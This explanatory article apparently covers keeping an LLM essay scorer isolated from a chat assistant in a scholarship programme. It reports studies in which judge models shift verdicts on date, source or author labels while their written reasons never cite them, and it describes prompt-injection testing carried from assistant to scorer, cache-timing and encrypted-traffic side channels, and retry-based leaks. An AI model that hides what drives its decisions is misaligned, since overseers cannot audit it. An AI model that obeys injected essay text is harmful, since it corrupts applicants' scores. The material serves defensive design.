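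Legal exam questions seem closer to those with one right answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three AI models grade answers from a mock Thai bar exam. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 with all the material, 0.57 without the grading rules and 0.47 without the model answer. The test covered only 15 answers, and graders can agree and still be wrong, but both documents affected the marks.

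Whether background helps can also depend on the case. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* reports that information explaining a user's request consistently improved safety judgements on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another.

### Drawing the boundary by relevance

The sources that a piece of work must agree with are separate from the conversation that produced it, so a designer can often give an evaluator the sources and leave out the conversation, as in a fresh-session review. The reply about house costs, for example, had to agree with the passages but not with what the user and the system had said beforehand.

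Kumar and colleagues adapt a more exact test from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied how machines and organisms regulate themselves. Let w be all the facts of a case, h(w) the part of them that reaches the evaluator, and a(y, w) the correct verdict on a piece of work y. The evaluator has enough information if, for any two cases w and w′ and every piece of work y:

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′)

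Material can be withheld from an evaluator only if it makes no difference to the verdict that any given piece of work deserves. The applicant's stay in hospital can be withheld because, under the programme's rules, the same essay deserves the same score whether or not she was ill. The evaluator does need the price in the passage, because it determines whether the reply is right.

The test identifies what an evaluator needs, but that material may be unsafe to provide. For example, Claude Code's classifier could use lookup results to tell whether an agent invented a job number, but those results might also contain planted instructions. A gateway may therefore have to pass on only a checked fact.

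### Passing on an agreed accommodation

Suppose another applicant tells the assistant that she has dyslexia, and the programme agrees not to penalise her spelling. The rubric gives 90 points for content and 10 for spelling and grammar. Her essay should get a different score from an identical essay by someone without this agreement, so the scoring has to account for the agreement somehow, but not for the rest of the chat.

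The programme could leave the matter to a person who doesn't score essays. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Good additional consideration processes*, which advises universities in England and Wales, recommends trained decision-makers with no significant prior involvement with the student. It says they should share the details with as few people as possible and give written reasons. The outcome need not be a higher mark. In one example, a student who felt ill during an exam asks for extra marks, and the university explains that it would normally offer a new sitting instead. A person can deal with circumstances that no rule anticipated, but this takes time, and two people may decide similar cases differently.

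A later deadline is simpler when the applicant has lost time or needs longer to write. The US Department of Justice's *ADA Requirements* includes extra time among the accommodations that test providers may have to offer so that results reflect a person's ability and not an impairment. If the software grants the extension and withholds the submission date from the scorer, the scorer needs no special instruction, and the accommodation can affect the score only through the text of the essay. But a writer with dyslexia may still make spelling mistakes with extra time, and she needs the extension before she submits. King's College London warns students that it can't make retrospective adjustments to coursework submitted without its disability coversheet.

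A fixed flag works better for spelling. The University of Reading (2023) lets authorised students attach a "green sticker" to their coursework. It asks markers of that work not to penalise poor spelling, poor grammar or awkward sentences, and to record whether they followed the recommendation. A model could receive a similar instruction if it came from an approved record. If the assistant could set the flag itself, an applicant might talk it into doing so.

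The sticker also mentions specific learning difficulties, which a scorer doesn't need to know about. When Kamruzzaman and Kim asked models to explain their choices between job candidates, the models often assumed that disabled people would be limited in creative tasks. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) examined GPT-4o's scoring of student essays and found larger errors for non-native English speakers when the model correctly identified them as non-native. Recognising them may not have caused the errors, since essays with more signs of the writer's first language may be harder to score. Still, it is safer to tell the scorer which criterion to ignore without giving the reason.

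The instruction also has to be specific. In the Thai study, one answer reached the right conclusion without naming an important section of the law, an omission the grading rules did not cover. The three human examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. A flag worded "take circumstances into account" would leave a scorer just as much room for interpretation.

The programme could avoid showing the scorer a flag. The scorer would mark content and spelling separately for everyone, and ordinary software would leave out the spelling mark where an accommodation applies. An essay with 63 of the 90 points for content and 3 of the 10 for spelling would normally score 66 out of 100. Without the spelling mark, its 63 out of 90 scales to 70 out of 100. The committee should see only the final score, because a visible flag could reveal the disability. For the tests its rules cover, the US Department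 of Justice prohibits marking scores in a way that shows the person had an accommodation.

This method works only if spelling mistakes don't also lower the content mark. The programme can check by having the scorer mark old essays twice, once as written and once with the spelling corrected. If the content marks differ, the software could correct the spelling in every essay before the scorer marks its content.

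## How can metadata reveal or alter what the text does not?

A programme can withhold every word of an applicant's chat from the scorer and still reveal that the chat took place. The software that handles applications creates metadata, which is data about an exchange, such as its existence, length, time or source. Some of this metadata may reach the scorer with the essay unless a programmer removes it.

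| Metadata | What it could suggest about an applicant |
|---|---|
| "Chat used" flag | She needed help or special arrangements |
| Length and time of the chat | Her problem was complicated, or she was awake at 3 a.m. |
| Place in the scoring queue | She submitted late, so she had an extension |
| File name | Her name, or the fact that this is her fifth draft |
| Number of retries | Her essay made the scorer return something other than a number |

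Metadata can also leak information in the other direction, from the scorer to the help desk. If the help desk can see when an applicant's record last changed, it can work out when the scorer reached her essay.

### What a "chat used" flag reveals

Suppose 10% of applicants have a health condition. Of these, 80% use the chat, perhaps to ask for extensions, while only 20% of the other applicants use it. These invented rates give the following numbers for 1,000 applicants:

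| | Used the chat | Did not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health condition | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No health condition | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 applicants with the flag, 80 have a condition, so the flag raises the probability of having one from 10% to about 31%. Its absence lowers the probability to 20 in 740, or about 2.7%.

On average, however, the flag carries very little information. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no fact with probability p, measured in bits, is:

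H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Before anyone sees the flag, the uncertainty about an applicant's health is H(0.10), or 0.469 bits. Afterwards it averages 0.26 × H(0.308) + 0.74 × H(0.027), or 0.364 bits. The difference, about 0.10 bits, is the mutual information between the flag and the condition. A designer who looked only at that number might wrongly think the flag is harmless.

The average is low because most applicants don't have the flag, and its absence says little about them. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, propose measuring each outcome separately. If x is a possible value of the secret and y is what the observer sees, the leakage is:

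leakage of y = log₂ of the largest value, over all x, of P(x | y) ÷ P(x)

For an applicant without the flag, this is log₂(0.973 ÷ 0.90), or 0.11 bits. For an applicant with the flag, it is log₂(0.308 ÷ 0.10), or 1.62 bits, which is more than fifteen times the average.

A rarer flag can be worse for the applicant who gets it. Suppose the software adds the code "medical extension" to one application in a thousand, and only when the applicant has a medical condition. The code carries about 0.003 bits of information on average, but when it appears, it reveals with certainty that the applicant has a condition. Saeidian and colleagues give healthcare as an example of a field where a guarantee about the average may not be enough.

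Other averages can hide the problem too. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) recounts that early researchers measured leaks by mutual information, until one of them, Smith, recognised its shortcomings and adopted min-entropy, which measures how much an observer's single best guess improves. By that standard, the "chat used" flag leaks nothing. With or without the flag, the best guess about any applicant is "no condition", which is right 90% of the time.

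Weak clues can also combine into a strong one. Suppose half of the chat users with a condition have long chats, compared with a tenth of the other chat users. Then 40 applicants with a condition and 18 without one have long chats. A scorer that receives both the flag and the chat length could estimate a 40 in 58 chance, or about 69%, that an applicant with a long chat has a condition.

### How judges respond to dates and sources

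Metadata affects a score only if the scorer acts on it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether models act on invented labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were asked to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. Added sentences dated one text in each pair to 2025 and the other to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

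GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 pairs when that answer had the newer date, but in only 42 when it had the older one, a verdict shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. Source labels also shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, by 18 points towards a "human expert" over an "unknown source". When one story was labelled as human and the other as the work of a language model, verdicts shifted towards the "human" text by 16 points in GPT-4o and 22 in Gemini.

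These figures are net changes, so opposite changes cancel out, and the labels may have altered more verdicts than the figures show. But a shift of 4 points in 100 pairs could easily be chance.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and to labels about the author. The table gives the results for the stories, which are closer to scholarship essays than the factual answers are. "Mentioned" is the percentage of written reasons that referred to the label.

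| Judge | New over old: shift | Mentioned | Human over model: shift | Mentioned | Educated over uneducated: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

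Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had only small and inconsistent effects. Preferring the newer text is partly defensible for factual answers, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but that reason hardly applies to a story.

All these models are now old, but newer ones still respond to labels. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing quality of four of his own texts from 0 to 10. He gave each text six file names, such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_ChatGPT", and each model rated every combination 152 times. The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but changing the file name of a single text moved its average mark by up to 0.39 points with Sol, 0.68 with Argon and 0.85 with Sonnet.

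Here too, the average hides differences between texts. Argon marked texts labelled "Chen" only 0.05 points below those labelled "Sergey" on average, but "Chen" gained 0.24 points on a sample exam answer and lost 0.35 on an extract from a book. An auditor who checked only the average would have found almost no bias. Popov found a similar mixture of general and text-specific effects in a second study of 90 texts written by models. He typed the file names into the prompt. A small follow-up suggests that uploading real files changes the effect, so a programme would have to test its own set-up.

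Even a note that a text is a revision can lower its mark. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that most models marked the same text lower when given a random low score for an earlier attempt, along with the attempt number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average mark fell from 5.00 to 4.80 out of 5 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision. It fell to 4.36 when the prompt gave the attempt number and earlier score, and whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference.

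Metadata can also shift approval decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models saw three past cases before deciding on a new request. Changing the recorded outcomes of those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. In four of the seven models tested, the recorded labels moved decisions in the same direction as the labels.

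Models don't follow every signal. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites one experiment in which false assurances from an automatic check made models worse at finding faults in code, but another in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

### Why written reasons are a poor audit

A committee may not detect such effects by asking the scorer to explain each mark and searching the explanations for mentions of the chat or the date. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues report that none of the models' written reasons mentioned a label, even where the label had changed many verdicts. The models wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

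The exceptions in the later study don't make the check much more useful. On the factual answers, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, yet their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points. They also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their reasons, although that label produced almost no net shift. Someone reading the reasons would therefore have missed most of the real effects and suspected some that weren't there.

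The models in these experiments had to give a brief reason, which left little room to mention everything that affected a verdict, but longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examined the step-by-step reasoning of seven models deciding on job candidates, loans and university admissions, looking for details that changed decisions but that the models rarely gave as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when a sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In the paper's printed example, the model treated the same level of debt as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

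Their method is a better audit because it compares decisions instead of explanations. For each application, a model writes two versions that differ in one detail, and the researchers count how often the decision changes in each direction. If b applications are accepted only with the detail and c only without it, McNemar's test uses:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A result above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For example, with 40 changes in one direction and 20 in the other, the result is (40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20), or about 6.7. Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they tested many details at once.

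The scholarship programme could do the same with last year's essays by comparing the awards with and without the "chat used" flag. This is the replay test for non-interference, with the metadata varied instead of the chat. The test works only for details that somebody thinks to vary. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow particular biases and hide them, their method caught 85% of them.

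### Loops, errors and retries

A program's behaviour can also create metadata that nobody defined a field for. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work at the security company SentinelAI, describe several leaks of this kind in CaMeL. They propose remedies but don't test them.

Their first example is a loop that repeats a harmless request a secret number of times. Each request reveals nothing by itself, but anyone who can count the requests in an access log learns the number. The scholarship software could leak in the same way if it scored most essays once and those near the cut-off three times. A staff member who could see the bill for each essay, but not the scores, would know which applicants were borderline.

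The second example is an error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition. Suppose an applicant asks the assistant to open her award letter before the results are public. If the software reports "access denied" when the letter exists and "file not found" when it doesn't, she learns the result without reading the letter. The software should give the same reply in both cases, as Goguen and Meseguer's definition of non-interference requires.

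An error like this reveals one bit, but retries can multiply the leak, as Garby and colleagues pointed out about CaMeL's retry loop. An attacker who could make a program fail whenever an applicant's score was below a number she chose could find any score from 0 to 100 in seven runs by halving the range each time.

A limit on retries has to apply to everything one person can start, much as Trident's feedback budget applies to a whole task. Suppose instead that the limit is three attempts per request, and that each request stops at the first success. An attacker could test for a score of at least 75, then 50, then 25. The request can end in four ways, so it reveals up to two bits, and four such requests would reveal the exact score.

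### What the remedies cost

Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the most direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant metadata out. The scholarship software should build each request from a fixed schema with only two fields, the rubric and the essay's text. This is safer than listing forbidden fields, because a field added to the database later won't reach the scorer by default. The software still has to match scores to applicants, so it needs a private table of reference numbers. These should be random, because numbers issued in order of submission would reveal who submitted late.

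Telling the scorer to ignore metadata is easier but less reliable. When Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on a summary, the earlier score and attempt number lowered the mark by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points. The same warning did work when the task was sorting business messages into three categories, removing an average accuracy loss of 7.8 percentage points. A programme that relied on a warning would have to test it on its own essays.

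Removing a field does more harm when the field contains real evidence. In the experiment with past cases, recorded outcomes that matched the human answer raised DeepSeek's agreement with that answer by about 20 percentage points, while outcomes that contradicted it lowered agreement by about 19. An evaluator that approves requests might therefore do worse without any record of earlier decisions. The scholarship scorer loses no such evidence, because the rubric gives no points for using or avoiding the chat.

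Random order breaks the link between an applicant's extension and her place in the queue. Position can't affect the context if a fresh instance scores each essay, but it matters when one prompt contains several texts. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) reports that, in tests, a Claude Sonnet model and Amazon's Nova Pro rated passages far lower in a batch than individually, except those at the very front. Order can also affect comparisons between pairs of essays. *LCES* (2025) found that reversing the order changed 51.4% of one small model's verdicts on a set of essays, though larger models were more consistent.

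Shuffling the order makes such effects random, which is fairer than penalising late applicants but still unfair to whoever draws a bad position. Averaging over several orders reduces the luck but requires more readings of each text. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) averaged over different orders of the criteria in a rubric, since that order can also shift marks. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, but the test used 8 or 12 readings of each text.

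Scoring all the essays in one batch at a set time hides when each one arrived. It also protects applicants from changes in the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that an upgrade within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, enough to decide an award. If the programme scored essays as they arrived, an upgrade just after the deadline would affect only applicants with extensions. The study recommends fixing the model version and regularly rescoring a standard set of essays. Rescoring a set of 20 detected four of the study's five shifts.

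The drawback is that everybody has to wait until the last extension expires. A second batch for late essays would shorten the wait, but it would reveal that everyone in it had an extension.

Making the same number of calls for every essay prevents the leak through the bill. If one essay in ten needs three readings and the rest need one, 1,000 essays normally take 1,200 calls. Giving every essay three readings takes 3,000 calls, two and a half times as many. Tallam and Miller also suggest combining repeated requests into one or limiting the length of a loop. A limit costs less but leaves part of the leak. A loop that can run zero to eight times has nine possible counts, which can reveal up to 3.2 bits. Timing needs separate treatment because equal numbers of calls can take different amounts of time.

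A scoring system should lose very little by limiting retries. If 2% of replies fail the format check at random, a single attempt leaves about 20 of 1,000 essays without a score, and three attempts leave fewer than one in 100,000. The software should resend the same request each time, without adding that an earlier attempt failed. Without an error message, the model can't correct its mistake, so an essay that fails for a reason other than chance will probably fail again. A person should review those essays, particularly since a planted instruction could be the cause.

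### Cues that remain in the essay

Even if the scorer receives only the rubric and the essay, it can get some cues about the author. A word-processor file can contain her name and the time she spent editing. The software can remove both by extracting plain text, but the text still contains her vocabulary, her grammar and any mention of her school or family.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models scoring essays pick up demographic cues from writing style, even without labels. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, two Gemma models approved 3 to 5 percentage points more applications when the wording was more formal or suggested better English, usually without giving this as a reason. Popov points out that the characteristic words and rhythms of model-written text are harder to remove than a file name.

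The programme could have another model rewrite every essay in a uniform style before scoring. That might hide some of these cues, but it would also remove much of the writing that the scorer is meant to judge under the rubric.

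## What do separate instances still share in hardware, network and weights?

A scorer whose context holds only the rubric and one essay may still run on the same machines as the assistant, reply over the same network and use the same weights. LLMbda's proof of non-interference assumes that each reply depends only on the text sent to the model, and shared equipment can break that assumption. Sometimes somebody can then work out a fact about text that another instance received, which is a readable leak. In other cases there is only influence, where activity elsewhere changes an output but nobody can decode anything from the change or use it to produce a particular result.

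### Prompt caches

Before a model replies, it processes the whole prompt and calculates a set of numbers for each token, which it uses again when processing later tokens. In virtually all chat models, a token's numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text produce the same numbers for that text. A provider can store the numbers from one request and reuse them for the next, which is called prompt caching. The model then has less to calculate and starts its reply sooner.

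Scoring suits caching because every request can begin with the same rubric. OpenAI's caching guide includes an evaluator example that puts the rubric and some marked samples first and the text to judge last. On most of OpenAI's current models, storing the shared opening costs 1.25 times the normal price, and each reuse costs a tenth of the normal price. Over 1,000 essays, the programme would pay about 101 times the normal price of the rubric instead of 1,000 times, if the opening is at least 1,024 tokens long and the stored copy doesn't expire between essays.

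The cache shouldn't change the score, since according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the reply is the same as it would be without caching. But the cache can leak information through timing. If a reply starts unusually quickly, somebody has probably sent a prompt with the same beginning in the last few minutes or hours.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They timed 250 replies to prompts whose beginning another request had just used, and 250 replies to new random prompts. Without caching, both sets of times would follow the same distribution. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far apart they are:

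D = the largest value, over all times t, of F₁(t) − F₂(t)

Here F₁(t) is the share of replies to prompts with repeated beginnings that started within t seconds, and F₂(t) is the same share for new prompts. If 70% of the first set and 30% of the second had started within 0.4 seconds, D would be at least 0.4. Gu and colleagues set the threshold so that chance alone would produce a positive result less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each set, a D just under 0.3 would pass.

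Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, one customer's request could speed up a reply to an unrelated customer. At OpenAI, this affected a model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search, while the chat model shared its cache only within each customer organisation. OpenAI fixed the problem before publication, and at least five providers, including OpenAI, made changes after the researchers contacted them.

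This kind of leak is mainly useful for confirming guesses. Someone with a copy of a rubric might learn whether the programme is using it, but Gu and colleagues could not find a practical way to read an unknown prompt. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and each attempt added their own text to the cache. Prompts that insert a personal detail into a known template may be easier to guess.

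Other researchers consider the threat more serious. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists two attacks that reportedly succeeded at least 89% of the time and needed roughly 110 to 310 requests per recovered token. At that rate, recovering a 1,000-token rubric would take at least 110,000 requests. Gu and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to real services, because one earlier demonstration ran without network delays and cleared the cache between measurements.

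### When a gateway pools its customers

Most providers now keep each customer organisation's cache separate, but this protects people only if they have separate accounts. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) examined OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. By default, OpenRouter sends its customers' requests through its own account, so a provider treats all those customers as one organisation. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested one model at each of three providers by having one customer send a random prompt and another send a prompt with the same beginning.

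| Provider | Direct access, separate accounts | OpenRouter's own account | OpenRouter with customers' own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Every reported count showed reuse | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Replies started after 0.39 seconds instead of 0.43 on average | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8% of requests showed reuse | No sharing found |

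Timings alone were inconclusive for Groq and OpenAI, so the evidence came from a metadata field in the reply that gives the number of tokens read from the cache, which is more precise than timing. Even the small figure for OpenAI indicates sharing, since two long random prompts would not match by accident.

The scholarship programme may have the same weakness on a smaller scale if its assistant and scorer use one account. An applicant could hardly exploit it, because a match has to begin at the first token and her messages come after the assistant's own instructions, which differ from the opening of the scorer's prompt. A contractor who maintains the help desk and can send complete requests through the account could more easily test guesses about the rubric.

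Separating the two caches is easy. Anthropic isolates caches by organisation and, except on Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock, also by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. OpenAI lets developers assign a different cache key to each user or customer, partly to prevent this kind of testing. An organisation that runs its own models can do something similar with vLLM, a widely used open-source program. vLLM's *Prefix caching* explains that a developer can add a value called a salt to each request, and only requests with the same salt can share cached work. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, rates a cache-timing weakness in vLLM versions before 0.9.0 as low in severity, at 2.6.

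Separate caches slow a service more when it has many unrelated users whose prompts overlap. When Chu and colleagues gave each user a separate cache, the wait for the first token grew by 2.3% to 8.9% with a smaller Llama model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a larger one. Delaying the fast replies would also hide the timing difference, but they would have to be as slow as the slowest uncached replies, which would remove most of the benefit of caching. Chu and colleagues instead keep each cached piece private until software has judged that it contains nothing sensitive. A separate cache adds almost no delay for the scholarship scorer, since all its requests begin with the same rubric and can still reuse the cached copy.

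### Batches and rounding

Providers also process many requests together in a batch to make better use of their hardware. Each request keeps its own text, but the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up the numbers for that request. The order matters because computers store a limited number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives this example:

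(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is so small compared with 10²⁰. Rounding differences inside a language model are far smaller and usually have no visible effect. But when two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply builds on that token.

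According to an analysis by He and Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), nearly all hosted models give different answers to identical requests mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies. This can happen even when the model is set to always pick the most likely token. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a test in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs.

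Heavy help-desk traffic could therefore change a score from 61 to 62, even though the scorer received no text from any chat. Strictly, that violates non-interference, which allows no change in the probability of any score. However, the applicant can't choose the direction of the change, and the committee can't learn from a 62 that anyone mentioned a hospital. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for software that monitors a model's internal calculations. Other requests in the batch can change a decision that is very close to its threshold, but the decision is still based on the request's own evidence.

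The best measurements concern refusals of harmful requests, not scores. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared three small models' answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Automatic grading suggested that 0.51% of the safety results changed, compared with 0.14% of the results on ordinary questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. Most of the others were grading mistakes, such as when a model refused in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

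Across 15 models, the rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39%, and safety answers were no more likely to change than others overall. Models whose wording varied most between batch conditions were also the most likely to change their decisions. Kadadekar separately tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch and found no overall effect, though the test could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. This result gives limited reassurance because Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases.

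A rate of 0.16% would mean between one and two changes per 1,000 decisions. Scores out of 100 may change more often than refusals, because a scorer choosing between 61 and 62 has many more chances of a near tie than one choosing between helping and refusing. The effect probably still matters less than the random word choice that most systems allow on purpose, which already changes an essay's score from run to run.

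Software can remove the effect by using batch-invariant kernels, routines that perform each request's calculations in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had seemed sensitive to batching, and 22 changed with vLLM's standard routines while none changed in its batch-invariant mode. This mode is slower. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead at about 34%, but this is a vendor's figure and the slowdown will vary with the model and hardware. A programme that uses a hosted model can't switch the mode on unless the provider offers it.

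Faulty software can do much more harm by mixing up requests. A monitor might store its findings by position in the batch, even though a new request takes over a position as soon as the earlier one finishes. Zhang and colleagues tested a safety policy with this mistake, and it released 878 responses to harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. They fixed the mistake by attaching the findings to each request's identifier and clearing old findings when a new request began. Scoring software that matched scores to essays by their order in a batch could make a similar mistake and give one applicant another's mark.

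### Encrypted traffic

Someone outside the system can also learn about a conversation from its network traffic. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted message is usually as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Most chat services stream their replies, sending each word or group of words as soon as the model produces it. An internet provider, a government or another person on the same Wi-Fi network can therefore observe the sizes of these pieces and the delays between them.

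In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals the topic of a question. They collected encrypted replies from 28 models to 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from sizes and times alone.

The classifiers were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the conversations on the topic (recall) and flags fewer others (precision). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on this data. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result, for one of Amazon's models, was 71.2%.

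A real observer would have a harder task because most conversations are about other topics. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. At 50% recall, only eight models still had perfect precision. For GPT-4.1 mini, precision fell to 10.5%, so about nine in ten flagged conversations would have been about other topics.

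The claim of no false alarms is uncertain. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on the 11,716 ordinary questions, its true error rate on such questions could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, an observer who found a fifth of the target conversations would be wrong about 93% of the conversations flagged. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, acknowledges that the amount and variety of the test data limit these projections, but an observer could improve the classifier with more data or by watching the same person repeatedly.

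In the scholarship system, someone sharing an applicant's Wi-Fi might infer that she was asking the chat instance about an illness, although the experiment tested only one, quite different topic. The scorer could not infer anything this way, because it receives text and not a record of network packets.

The score might also leak to an observer who can watch the link between the programme and the model provider. A reply of "100" is one character longer than "61", so its size could reveal a perfect score if the rest of the message had a fixed length. To prevent this, the software could ask for three digits every time, as in "061".

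OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models on its Azure service. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each streamed piece, which hides its true size. Other providers declined to act or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

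McDonald and Bar Or also measured how well three defences work on GPT-4o mini, one of the most exposed models. The percentages are areas under the precision–recall curve.

| Defence | Without it | With it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Words sent in groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Dummy packets added at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

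Microsoft nevertheless judges that its fix has removed the practical risk. This could be true even if a classifier still scores 92.9% on evenly mixed data, because it may raise far too many false alarms when the topic is rare. But that judgement applies to the attacks known at the time. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found full defences in only one of seven common types of deployment, and reported recovering much of the content of medical and legal conversations, not just their topics. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects further examples, including one that exploits a common method of speeding up replies to identify which of 50 known prompts a user has sent.

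The help desk can reduce the risk by turning off streaming, as Microsoft suggests. Applicants would wait longer for an answer to appear, and an observer could still see its total length and how long it took. Answers about deadlines are usually short, so the wait should be tolerable.

### The same weights

Two instances of one model tend to make the same mistakes and favor the same kinds of writing because they share the same weights. This similarity involves no communication between them. An applicant's remark to the assistant doesn't change the weights, so it can't reach the scorer through them.

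The correlation matters when a programme uses a second instance to check the first. Suppose each instance misses a serious fault in an essay with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The probability that both miss it is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each instance misses a fault 20% of the time and the misses are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time. With perfect correlation, this rises to 20%, so the second reading adds nothing. The overlap between fresh sessions in Song's review study suggests that the correlation is substantial.

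Shared weights could also favour some applicants through self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing by others. If applicants can ask the assistant to improve a paragraph, a scorer with the same weights might mark the result higher because it resembles its own writing. Khullar and colleagues found that a fresh context removed most of the leniency they measured, but they studied code and actions, and taste may matter more in marking essays. To check, the programme could have another developer's model score the same essays and see whether its own scorer gives relatively higher marks to those the assistant edited.

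Shared weights may also help an attacker. An applicant can try different injected instructions in the chat and see at once which ones the assistant obeys. Those instructions are more likely to work on a scorer with the same weights, and she can paste them into her essay. This requires no direct connection between the instances, because she carries the information from one to the other. Using a different model for the scorer makes this testing less useful and also reduces shared errors, but the scorer could still be vulnerable because some injections work on many models.

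### Memory and training

A boundary that holds while the scorer is running can still fail later if the system keeps what an applicant said. A prompt cache is a minor concern because it expires (within 24 hours at OpenAI) and never adds text to another request. Persistent memory is a greater concern because it does add text to later requests. Suppose the assistant saves a note that an applicant spent two months in hospital, and she applies again the following year. If the programme has since given its scorer access to the same memory, perhaps to recognise resubmitted essays, the note can enter the scorer's context. The scorer therefore needs to run with memory off, and the programme has to check this again whenever it changes the software.

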